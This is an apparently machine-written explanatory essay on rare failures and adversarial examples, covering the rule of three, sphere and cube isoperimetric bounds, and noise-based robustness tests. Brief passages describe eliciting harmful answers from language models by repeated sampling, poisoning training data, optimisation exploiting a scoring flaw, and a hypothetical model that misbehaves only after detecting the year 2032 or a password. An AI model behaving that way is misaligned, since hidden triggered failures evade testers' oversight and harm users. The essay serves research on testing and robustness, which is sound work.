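# Failures that are rare in random tests but easy to find by search, and what this means for AI safety

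## What random tests measure and what a search can reach

A computer system can fail so rarely that millions of random tests find no failures, yet someone who searches in the right way can make it fail on demand. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem since 2013, when a group from Google, New York University and two other institutions found that image-recognition networks with excellent test scores would misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. The problem now matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model, and those tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

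### Two ways to describe a system's failures

The error set, E, is the set of all inputs on which a system fails. Its measure, μ(E), is the probability that a randomly drawn input falls in E, given how likely each input is to turn up. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) is the source of this notation. Nobody can list E for a system of any size, so testers draw inputs at random and divide the number of failures by the number of tests. The result, called the sampled failure rate, is an estimate of μ(E). Because μ(E) depends on the users as well as the system, it changes if people start asking different questions, even though E stays the same.

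The distance to the nearest failure is how far a given input must change before the system fails. For images, researchers often use the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues call the average of this distance over typical inputs d(E). The definitions don't tie d(E) to μ(E), so a very small error set could be far from most inputs or close to nearly all of them. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input, found by search, on which a model fails although it handles the original correctly. When μ(E) and d(E) are both small, the model handles most typical inputs correctly but has adversarial examples close to most of them.

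Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A prompt may produce 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes m independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/m. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/m is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,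 Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a colleague reported a complication rate of zero, and gave it as valid for more than 30 cases.

The bound is weak for test sets of the size people use. A thousand clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion daily uses. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as real use, so a thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions.

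A network can make no errors on a very large random test even when inputs that it gets wrong exist. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, then tested it on 20 million random points. It made no errors. By the rule of three, its failure rate was at most about 1.5 in 10 million, and the test could not rule out a rate of zero. The rate was not zero, because a search that followed the network's gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest) found misclassified points. These points lay on the same spheres as the test points, so the random test could have drawn them.

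### A lock with eight digits

A combination lock shows why random sampling can miss a failure that a search would find. The lock has one correct eight-digit code, and the failure is that a stranger opens it. There are 100 million possible codes, so a random try succeeds with probability 10^-8. A tester who enters a million random codes has about a 1% chance of hitting the right one. Otherwise, the tester sees no failures and gets a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, which is 300 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 300 million random tries with no failures.

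This tester is doing blind search, which means trying inputs at random without using the results of earlier tries. If the lock has a defect and clicks at each correct digit, a thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and move to the next. With eight dials of ten positions each, the thief needs at most 80 tries, and 44 on average. The thief is doing guided search, in which the results of earlier tries determine the next one.

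Both locks have the same error set, a single code, and the same failure rate. A tester who enters whole codes at random and records only "open" or "shut" will get the same results from either. But a search could take up to 100 million tries without clicks and at most 80 with them, because clicks let the searcher solve each of the eight dials separately, in at most ten tries each. A lock that clicks only once the first four digits are all correct falls in between, taking at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 10,000 for the second. So the number of tries needed to find a failure depends not just on its rarity but on how much a searcher learns from the tries that miss. On a lock that never clicks, a guided search is no better than going through the codes one by one.

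Most image-recognition networks provide strong guidance to a search for their mistakes. A network outputs graded confidences, and anyone with access to its internal weights can compute, for every pixel at once, whether making it lighter or darker would push the network towards a mistake.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They used a standard gradient-based optimisation method to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label (a number that falls as the network becomes more confident in that label). They then adjusted the weighting to keep the change small. The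 search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried.

One experiment compared search with chance directly, using three small networks trained on handwritten digits. The images had 784 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Changes found by search, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, raised each network's error to 100%, while random noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. In a separate comparison, noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified. The searched changes broke the networks because of their direction, meaning the pattern of brightening and darkening across pixels, rather than their size alone. Random noise almost never has such a pattern.

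Changes designed for one network also raised the error of networks trained on a separate half of the data, to between 5% and 8%, so the failures were not specific to one training run. Enlarging the changes to about 0.1 per pixel raised those errors to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size still produced errors below 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They suggested that these pockets might lie close to virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so random tests have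 zero probability of finding an error, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number drawn.

This explanation is thin because it gives no mechanism by which training would create such pockets. The comparison with the rational numbers also exaggerates how rare the pockets are. The rational numbers have a measure of exactly zero, but an ordinary network's output varies continuously, so a confidently misread image is surrounded by a small region of misread images with nonzero volume. The size of that volume was an open question, and Szegedy and colleagues said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such failures occur. Within a year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a different cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave too much like linear functions, in which hundreds of tiny changes, each in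 the harmful direction, add up to a large one.

### Three ways to reach a rare failure

Rare failures can occur without any search if a system is used often enough. If a billion people each try one random code on the eight-digit lock, about ten of them will open it. Likewise, a failure with probability 10^-8 per use occurs about ten times a day in a system with a billion daily uses, even if nobody is attacking it. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

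If failures average ten a day, the chance of a day without any is about one in 22,000. If they average one a day, the chance of at least one failure that day is 63%. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the average and the probability as the same number, which works only when the average is far below one. Safety tests for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that such tests can miss failures for two reasons: real users ask different things from the testers, or there are so many more users than testers. Better-chosen test prompts address only the first problem.

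An attacker can search for failures by using any feedback the system gives about which attempts come closer. Even without feedback, an attacker can find many failures by repeating the same requests. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the other four models, that share ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

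These percentages are uncertain because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer was safe. The most resistant model was flagged on only 17.9% of requests, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers. The broad result, that many requests have a small but nonzero chance of getting a harmful answer, therefore probably holds.

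Optimisation can also find rare failures, without luck or an attacker. Here it means any process that compares many options and keeps whichever scores best. Training does this when it adjusts a model's weights, and a model does it when it compares possible plans for a task. If a flaw in the scoring gives a top score to one harmful plan in 100 million, random sampling will almost never find that plan, but a process that moves towards higher scores may go straight to it.

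A model could also time its failures, so that they are negligible at first but become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025) gives a hypothetical example in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. The model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests before then would find nothing, but afterwards the failure might be routine.

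A remedy for one of these problems may do little for the others. Halving μ(E) halves the number of accidents among ordinary users, but it can leave in place the feedback that guides an attacker's search. In the lock example, removing one of two codes doesn't remove the clicks, so a thief would still need about 80 tries to find the other.

### Five views of the gap

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between testing and searching, and about how to deal with it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the gap follows from geometry, because in many spaces with hundreds of dimensions almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small. Others think the gap is partly an illusion, since a model's error rate on inputs with random noise already indicates how near the closest adversarial example is. A third group attributes the gap to the data and the training, and expects it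 to be much smaller in models that learn different features or learn from more data. Jones and colleagues hold that samples can be used to forecast rare failures, because the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the most dangerous failures call for methods stronger than sampling, which estimate the probability of a failure without running the model on an input that triggers it.

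## The case that high-dimensional geometry puts failures near ordinary inputs

The geometric argument rests on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any set that is not extremely small. If a model's inputs fill such a space, an architecture or training method can keep failures far from ordinary inputs only by making them rarer, and even a huge cut in the failure rate adds little distance. Gilmer and colleagues worked out this argument on a task simple enough that they could calculate the greatest possible distance for a given failure rate and compare trained networks with it.

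### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The task uses two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, and the right answer depends only on its length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Half the inputs come from each sphere, and every point on a sphere is equally likely.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million random tests. To search for errors, they started from a random point, moved it a little along the network's gradient, and rescaled it to its original length so that it stayed on its sphere. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error. On the inner sphere, the errors were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

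Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how random tests could miss these errors. A slice along two random directions cuts each sphere in a circle, and in that slice the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the two circles. In a slice along two directions that the search found, the network misclassified the whole outer circle as belonging to the inner sphere. Directions like these make up so little of the space that none of the 10 million random points from the outer sphere fell into the error region.

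Errors were farther from ordinary inputs when there were fewer dimensions. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.18 in 500. Below 100 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors once the network had trained for long enough, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

### A network with most of its coefficients wrong

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose errors they could find with algebra. This "quadratic network" rotates the input, squares each of the 500 resulting numbers, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total is above 1, it classifies the point as belonging to the outer sphere. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

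With unlimited training data, the network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million random tests, but at least 65% of its coefficients were wrong, and its estimated error rate was too low for any practical random test to measure. The paper's main text reports 325 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10^-20, while a figure caption reports 394 and 10^-11, and a later passage agrees with the caption. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

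A network can have coefficients this wrong and still be this accurate because a random point's length is spread over all 500 directions. On the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is 0.8, the network classifies almost every random point correctly, however scattered the individual coefficients are. But one bad coefficient is enough for a search to find an error. If one coefficient is 1.2, shifting a point's length into that direction raises the sum towards 1.2, and the network then classifies an inner-sphere point as being on the outer sphere.

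Gilmer and colleagues estimate such error rates with a normal (bell-curve) approximation. For coefficients that follow a bell curve with average 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, this gives an error rate on the inner sphere of about 10^-18, although roughly half of the coefficients are outside the correct range. They also calculate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62% of its input and have an estimated error rate of 10^-14.

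Training does not necessarily remove such errors. In one run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect set of coefficients and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if it starts to misclassify a few extremely rare ones.

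### Why failures cannot all stay far away

If a model's error set has a fixed size μ on a sphere, the arrangement that keeps it as far as possible from ordinary inputs is a single round cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. If the failures were scattered instead, each would have many inputs around it.

This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when all points within a given distance of it are added. Mathematicians call the enlarged set an expansion. Among sets of a given size on a sphere, caps have the smallest expansion. An error set of size μ therefore can't be farther, on average, from points on the sphere than a cap of the same size.

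To find that distance, put the cap around the north pole and consider the height of a random point, meaning its coordinate along the axis through the pole. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. The height therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. When n is large, heights follow a normal distribution closely. The cap has size μ if it starts at the height that a random point exceeds with probability μ. That height is Φ^-1(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ^-1(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, at a height near zero, so a typical point has to climb about this far to reach the cap. This gives the limit:

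d(E) ≤ about Φ^-1(1 − μ)/√n

A failure rate of 1% corresponds to a cap covering 1% of the sphere's surface. In three dimensions, that cap starts at a height of 0.98, which is 78 degrees above the equator. In 500 dimensions, it starts at a height of Φ^-1(0.99)/√500 = 2.33/√500 = 0.10, which is only 6 degrees above the equator.

The table gives the limit in 500 dimensions for several failure rates. The last column uses the rule of three.

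| Failure rate | Greatest possible average distance to a failure | Clean random tests needed to establish the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 300 |
| 10^-6 | 0.21 | 3 million |
| 10^-9 | 0.27 | 3 billion |
| 10^-20 | 0.41 | 3 × 10^20 |

Gilmer and colleagues state the theorem only up to a constant factor. They checked the formula by averaging the distances from a million random points to actual caps, and the results closely matched.

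The limit holds for any model, but a real network's failures could be much closer than the limit requires. To test this, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and searched for the nearest errors several times during training. The distances they found were always close to the greatest possible for the network's error rate at the time. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters gave similar results to the quadratic network. A few networks appeared slightly better than the limit, partly because a search does not always find the nearest error.

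These measurements are the best evidence for the geometric view, at least on this task. If networks of very different designs already keep their failures about as far from ordinary inputs as their failure rates allow, a new design can do little to move failures further away except by lowering the failure rate. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that, by the same geometry, most errors are close to a correctly classified point, so a detector has no special feature to look for that would separate errors found by an attacker from errors that occur by chance.

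Gilmer and colleagues estimated error rates from a million random points, so they could not plot the most accurate networks, which made no errors in that sample. The network with failures at a distance of 0.18 made no errors in ten million tests on the inner sphere, so its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10 million, which would put the limit on that distance at 0.22. If the true rate was 10^-20, the limit was 0.41, and the network's failures were much closer than they had to be.

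### How rare a failure must be to stay away

The limit on distance grows slowly as failures become rarer, because Φ^-1(1 − μ) grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/μ). Cutting the failure rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million roughly doubles the limit, from 0.10 to 0.21. Doubling it again requires a failure rate near 10^-21.

According to the formula, the failure rate would have to be near 10^-110 to keep failures at an average distance of 1, which is comparable with the distance between random points. The normal approximation is poor that far into the tail, and an exact calculation for a cap at distance 1, measured along the sphere, gives about 10^-135. Random testing could not distinguish either rate from zero.

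But the theorem does not apply when μ = 0, because there is then no error set to be near. For example, the quadratic network with 500 correct coefficients solved the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the spheres result as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The result rules out only the combination of a small, nonzero failure rate and a large distance between ordinary inputs and errors.

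### Several classes on a sphere or a cube

A different theorem does cover perfect classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered inputs from several classes, such as pictures of cats and dogs, that may overlap and may have any distribution with a finite peak density. Their Theorem 1 concerns the unit sphere. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and let V_c be the highest density of that class compared with an even spread. V_c is 1 if the class covers the whole sphere evenly, and 1,000 if its points are somewhere 1,000 times as dense as that. Draw a random point from the class. Then, with probability at least

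1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier already gets the point wrong or there is a point within distance ε, measured along the sphere, that the classifier puts in a different class.

The proof starts with the region that the classifier does not label c, which covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of this region cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within ε of a half-sphere, which cover all but at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of it. Only the remaining points are safe. The class is at most V_c times as dense there as it would be if spread evenly over the sphere, so at most V_c times that fraction of the class is safe.

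With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is e^-5, and the theorem covers 99.6% of an evenly spread class. If the peak density of the class, V_c, is 1,000 times that of an even spread, the same formula gives a probability of at least −3.2, which guarantees nothing. Raising ε slightly to 0.15 restores the guarantee, and the theorem then covers 99.2% of this more concentrated class. The theorem is much weaker when V_c grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the ε it needs then no longer shrinks as dimensions are added.

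Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for a cube, which is a more natural home for images, since each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. With U_c as the peak density of the class in the cube and the usual straight-line distance, the probability is at least

1 − U_c × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Shafahi and colleagues print 2π instead of π in the exponent, but their lemma gives π, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the corrected form. The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines the size of the cube, whose longest diagonal is √n. For an evenly spread class, 99.3% of points lie within a distance of 1 of a different label or already have the wrong one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the diagonal is 388. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the picture alters each number by 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual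 scale of 256 brightness levels.

A class spread evenly over this cube would consist of pictures of pure static, so the example is extreme. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a result that requires much less spread. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, and the class occupies at least ½ × exp(−πε²) of the cube, then at least one point in the class has an adversarial example within ε. For ε = 10, a size they used for pictures that still looked normal, the class would need to occupy only about 10^-137 of the cube. But this result guarantees only that at least one picture is vulnerable, and doesn't show that most are.

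The strength of the cube theorem depends on how one measures a change. The theorem is fairly strong if the measure is the number of altered values. For an evenly spread class in 3,072 dimensions, changing at most 128 values is enough to cause a failure for 99% of points. Many researchers instead limit the largest change to any single value, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing under that measure. For example, a classifier might use only one pixel and check whether it is brighter than 0.5. Crossing its boundary takes an average change of 0.25 to that pixel, which is tiny compared with the diagonal of a large cube but large by the single-value measure. The weakness therefore comes from the cube itself, and a better proof would not remove it.

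A classifier that can answer "don't know" can also avoid the theorem's conclusion if it gives definite labels to only a small part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this would make the classifier safer but less useful, since an attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region.

### Errors and changes of label

Shafahi and colleagues can cover perfect classifiers because they define adversarial examples more broadly than Gilmer and colleagues do. They count a nearby point whenever the classifier's label for it differs from the class of the original point, even if the new label is correct. Suppose a program labels temperatures below 20 degrees "cold" and all others "warm", and never makes a mistake. If someone changes a reading from 19.9 to 20.1, the program correctly changes its label, but the new reading is still an adversarial example under their definition.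 Gilmer and colleagues count only points the classifier mislabels, so under their definition this program has no adversarial examples.

The broader definition makes the theorem apply more widely but weakens its conclusion. Shafahi and colleagues prove that most points are either already misclassified or close to a boundary between labels. Being close to a boundary leads to a failure only if the boundary is in the wrong place. For photographs this distinction usually matters little, because a tiny change to a picture of a cat does not turn it into a picture of a dog, so any new label is an error.

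Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compared the definitions on a task where they give different results, and found that counting label changes can also make a model look safer than it is. They studied rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits, and a model has learned a rule that lists those 10 and 90 others. On random bits the model almost always answers "no", and about 50 bits would have to flip before it answered "yes", so it looks very robust when measured by label changes. But flipping about five bits is usually enough to make "yes" the correct answer, and the model still answers "no". Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend defining adversarial examples by errors, as Gilmer and colleagues do.

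### Beyond spheres and cubes

Diochnos and colleagues used the error definition to obtain a limit for strings of n random bits, much like the one for the sphere. If a model fails on 1% of strings, the average string is at most about 1.17√n bit flips from a failure, or 117 flips for 10,000 bits. The calculation is nearly the same as for the cap. The number of ones in a random string is roughly normal, with standard deviation √n/2, and 2.33 standard deviations is about 1.16√n.

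Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument requires only the space's concentration function, α(ε), and not the exact shape of the worst error set. This function is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set covering at least half of it. They proved that if the failure rate is greater than α(ε), more than half of all inputs lie within ε of a failure.

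To see why, suppose that at least half of the space were farther than ε from every failure. Expanding that region by ε would leave out at most a share α(ε) of the space. The error set is larger than that, so the expanded region would contain a failure. That failure would lie within ε of an input in the original region, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs are therefore within ε of a failure, and expanding that set by a further ε₂ leaves out at most a share α(ε₂) of the space.

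The result is strongest in spaces called normal Lévy families, after Paul Lévy, who noticed the effect on spheres in 1951. In these spaces α(ε) is at most k₁ × exp(−k₂nε²), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and distances are scaled so that typical ones stay about the same as n grows. Half of the inputs then lie within about √(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂n)) of a failure, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the failure rate μ is constant. Spheres, cubes, balls, normal distributions and the group of rotations all belong to such families. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities on the rotation group to image networks with random weights.

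Inputs made of many independent parts also form a normal Lévy family, whatever the distribution of each part, if distance is the number of parts that differ. With 10,000 parts and a failure rate of one in a million, changing at most 430 parts can turn 99% of inputs into failures. The proof uses only the size of the error set, so a "failure" can be any unwanted behaviour, not just a wrong label. But the words of a text and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

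Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same reasoning to training data. They treated a training set of independent examples as a point in a space with one coordinate per example. Suppose that a deterministic training method has a 1% chance of producing a bad model because of an unlucky random draw of examples. Then most training sets lie close to one that produces a bad model. With a million examples, an attacker who can see the whole set could raise the chance of a bad model from 1% to 99% by replacing about 3,000 of them, and every replacement could have a correct label. Like the other theorems, this one shows that suitable changes exist, but it doesn't establish whether an algorithm can find them in a reasonable amount of time.

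All of these results weaken when the failure rate is exponentially small in n. If μ is e^(−an) for some constant a, then ln(1/μ) grows in proportion to n, and the distance in the formula no longer shrinks as dimensions are added. For example, the rate of 10^-110 for the sphere is roughly e^(−n/2) with n = 500.

The combination lock from earlier shows that failures this rare can be far from almost all inputs. A lock with n digits has a failure rate of 10^-n, and a random code has 0.9n wrong digits on average, or 7.2 for an eight-digit lock. A thief can still open the eight-digit lock in at most 80 tries if it clicks at each correct digit. Good feedback can therefore make a search succeed even where the geometric argument does not apply. A model that misbehaves only after one exact, long password would be much like the lock.

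### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs are not spread evenly over a cube, but they might be produced from random inputs that are spread out. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator turns a list of d random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image. Real image generators often work this way. The key assumption is that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, for some constant L.

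A classifier of images then also divides up the space of lists, where an isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions applies. In that space, the sets that expand least are those on one side of a flat boundary. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within distance η of a change of label is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. The average image, scaled to match the lists, is about √d long. If L is 1, a change of length 2 is 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The altered image also comes from the generator, so an attacker doesn't have to leave the set of natural-looking images.

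A single flat boundary through the centre is the best case for the classifier. With d = 100, it puts 4% of lists within 0.05 of a change of label. A classifier that divides the space less neatly puts more lists that close. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard of unit cells, for which their formula gives more than 99%.

Their theorem may also explain why, as Szegedy and colleagues found, changes designed for one network often fool another. If two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of images, and no class is too large, then for at least 79% of images there is a single change of length at most 2L that alters both classifiers' labels. The classifiers need not share an architecture or training data.

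The geometric view faces a difficulty because the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, who count any change of label, covers every way of labelling images, including a person's. If images came from a very smooth generator with very many dimensions, tiny changes would also alter how people label most pictures. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry" and not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

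Fawzi and colleagues also calculated their limit for generators trained on real pictures, with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit implies that a change of at most 10% of the image's length must be enough to alter the label of at least a quarter of images. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 3.9%, the measured distance was 0.02%, about 500 times smaller than the limit. Requiring the altered picture to come from the generator raised the distance to 0.59%, still 17 times smaller. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, since the measured distance between the generator's input lists was only about five times smaller than the limit.

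A second network was trained on the same photographs with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs found by search. Its distance was 0.2%, ten times that of the ordinary network, although its error rate was 16%, four times as high. Networks on the spheres were already close to the limit, so their distance could grow only if they made fewer errors. The ordinary network was so far below the limit on the photographs that a change in training increased the distance even though errors became more common.

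## The case that noise tests already reveal the failures that search finds

The adversarially trained network that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi measured made four times as many errors on CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary network, yet its errors were ten times as far away. This seems to break the link between how often a model fails and how near its failures are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the link holds if one counts errors on noisy pictures instead of clean ones. In their view, the errors caused by random noise belong to the same set as those found by guided search. The search reaches the nearest part of the set, while the noise lands much farther out. If so, a tester who samples the right kind of noise would see failures without searching and could estimate how close the nearest one is.

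### From an error rate to a distance

Take a picture that a model classifies correctly, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n numbers. Suppose that the boundary of the error set near this picture is a flat plane at distance d, and that everything beyond the plane is an error. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however large n is. A noisy copy is an error if this variable exceeds d. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives:

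d = −σΦ^-1(μ)

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ^-1(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 numbers. So if one in a hundred random changes of that length causes an error, there is also an error about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

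### How well the formula fits real networks

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on photographs. For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. They tested five networks. Three were for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy pictures and one with adversarial training. Two were for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy pictures. For most pictures the distance was close to 2.33σ, so the adversarial examples were about as near as the error rates in noise implied. The strange "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested were not needed to explain them.

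The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error, while training on noise mainly increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate. A noise test would therefore have underestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness.

The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error, making a model look safer than it is. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture (with σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label did not show how close another was.

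The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape, but it applies to noisy pictures, not clean ones. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ^-1(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues searched for errors near each of 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. All five networks were close to the theorem's limit, so errors could be much farther from the noisy pictures only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

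The clean picture could still be far from any error. For example, a model could be right about everything within 5.7 of a certain CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noise has a length between 5.4 and 5.7, and the roughly 1% of noisy copies that land beyond 5.7 are errors. A typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.7 away. So the conclusion that clean pictures are also close to errors depends on networks having fairly flat boundaries, which measurements show they do.

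One network without such a boundary was adversarially trained to read handwritten digits. It resisted small changes to every pixel, but it read only 78% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but doesn't help against large ones.

Noise tests exposed several defences that had only appeared to work. These defences, such as compressing a picture before classifying it, left the errors in place but spoiled the gradients that a search follows. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so spoiling them can't hide the errors. Ford and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

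However, the result of a noise test depends on the kind of noise. Both adversarial training and noise training made the CIFAR-10 networks worse at recognising pictures with fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast, the ordinary network was 86% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55%. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of pictures with heavy static, but only 10% of the same pictures after compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

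### Why random noise has to be so much larger

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already worked out how much longer a random change must be than the shortest harmful one. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random change's length points toward the boundary, as with the height of a random point on the sphere, so the change must be about √n times as long as the shortest one. (They write this factor as √d, but here d is the distance to the boundary.) For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388. This agrees with the half-space formula, since noise of length √n × d has σ = d and crosses the plane with probability Φ(−1), or 16%.

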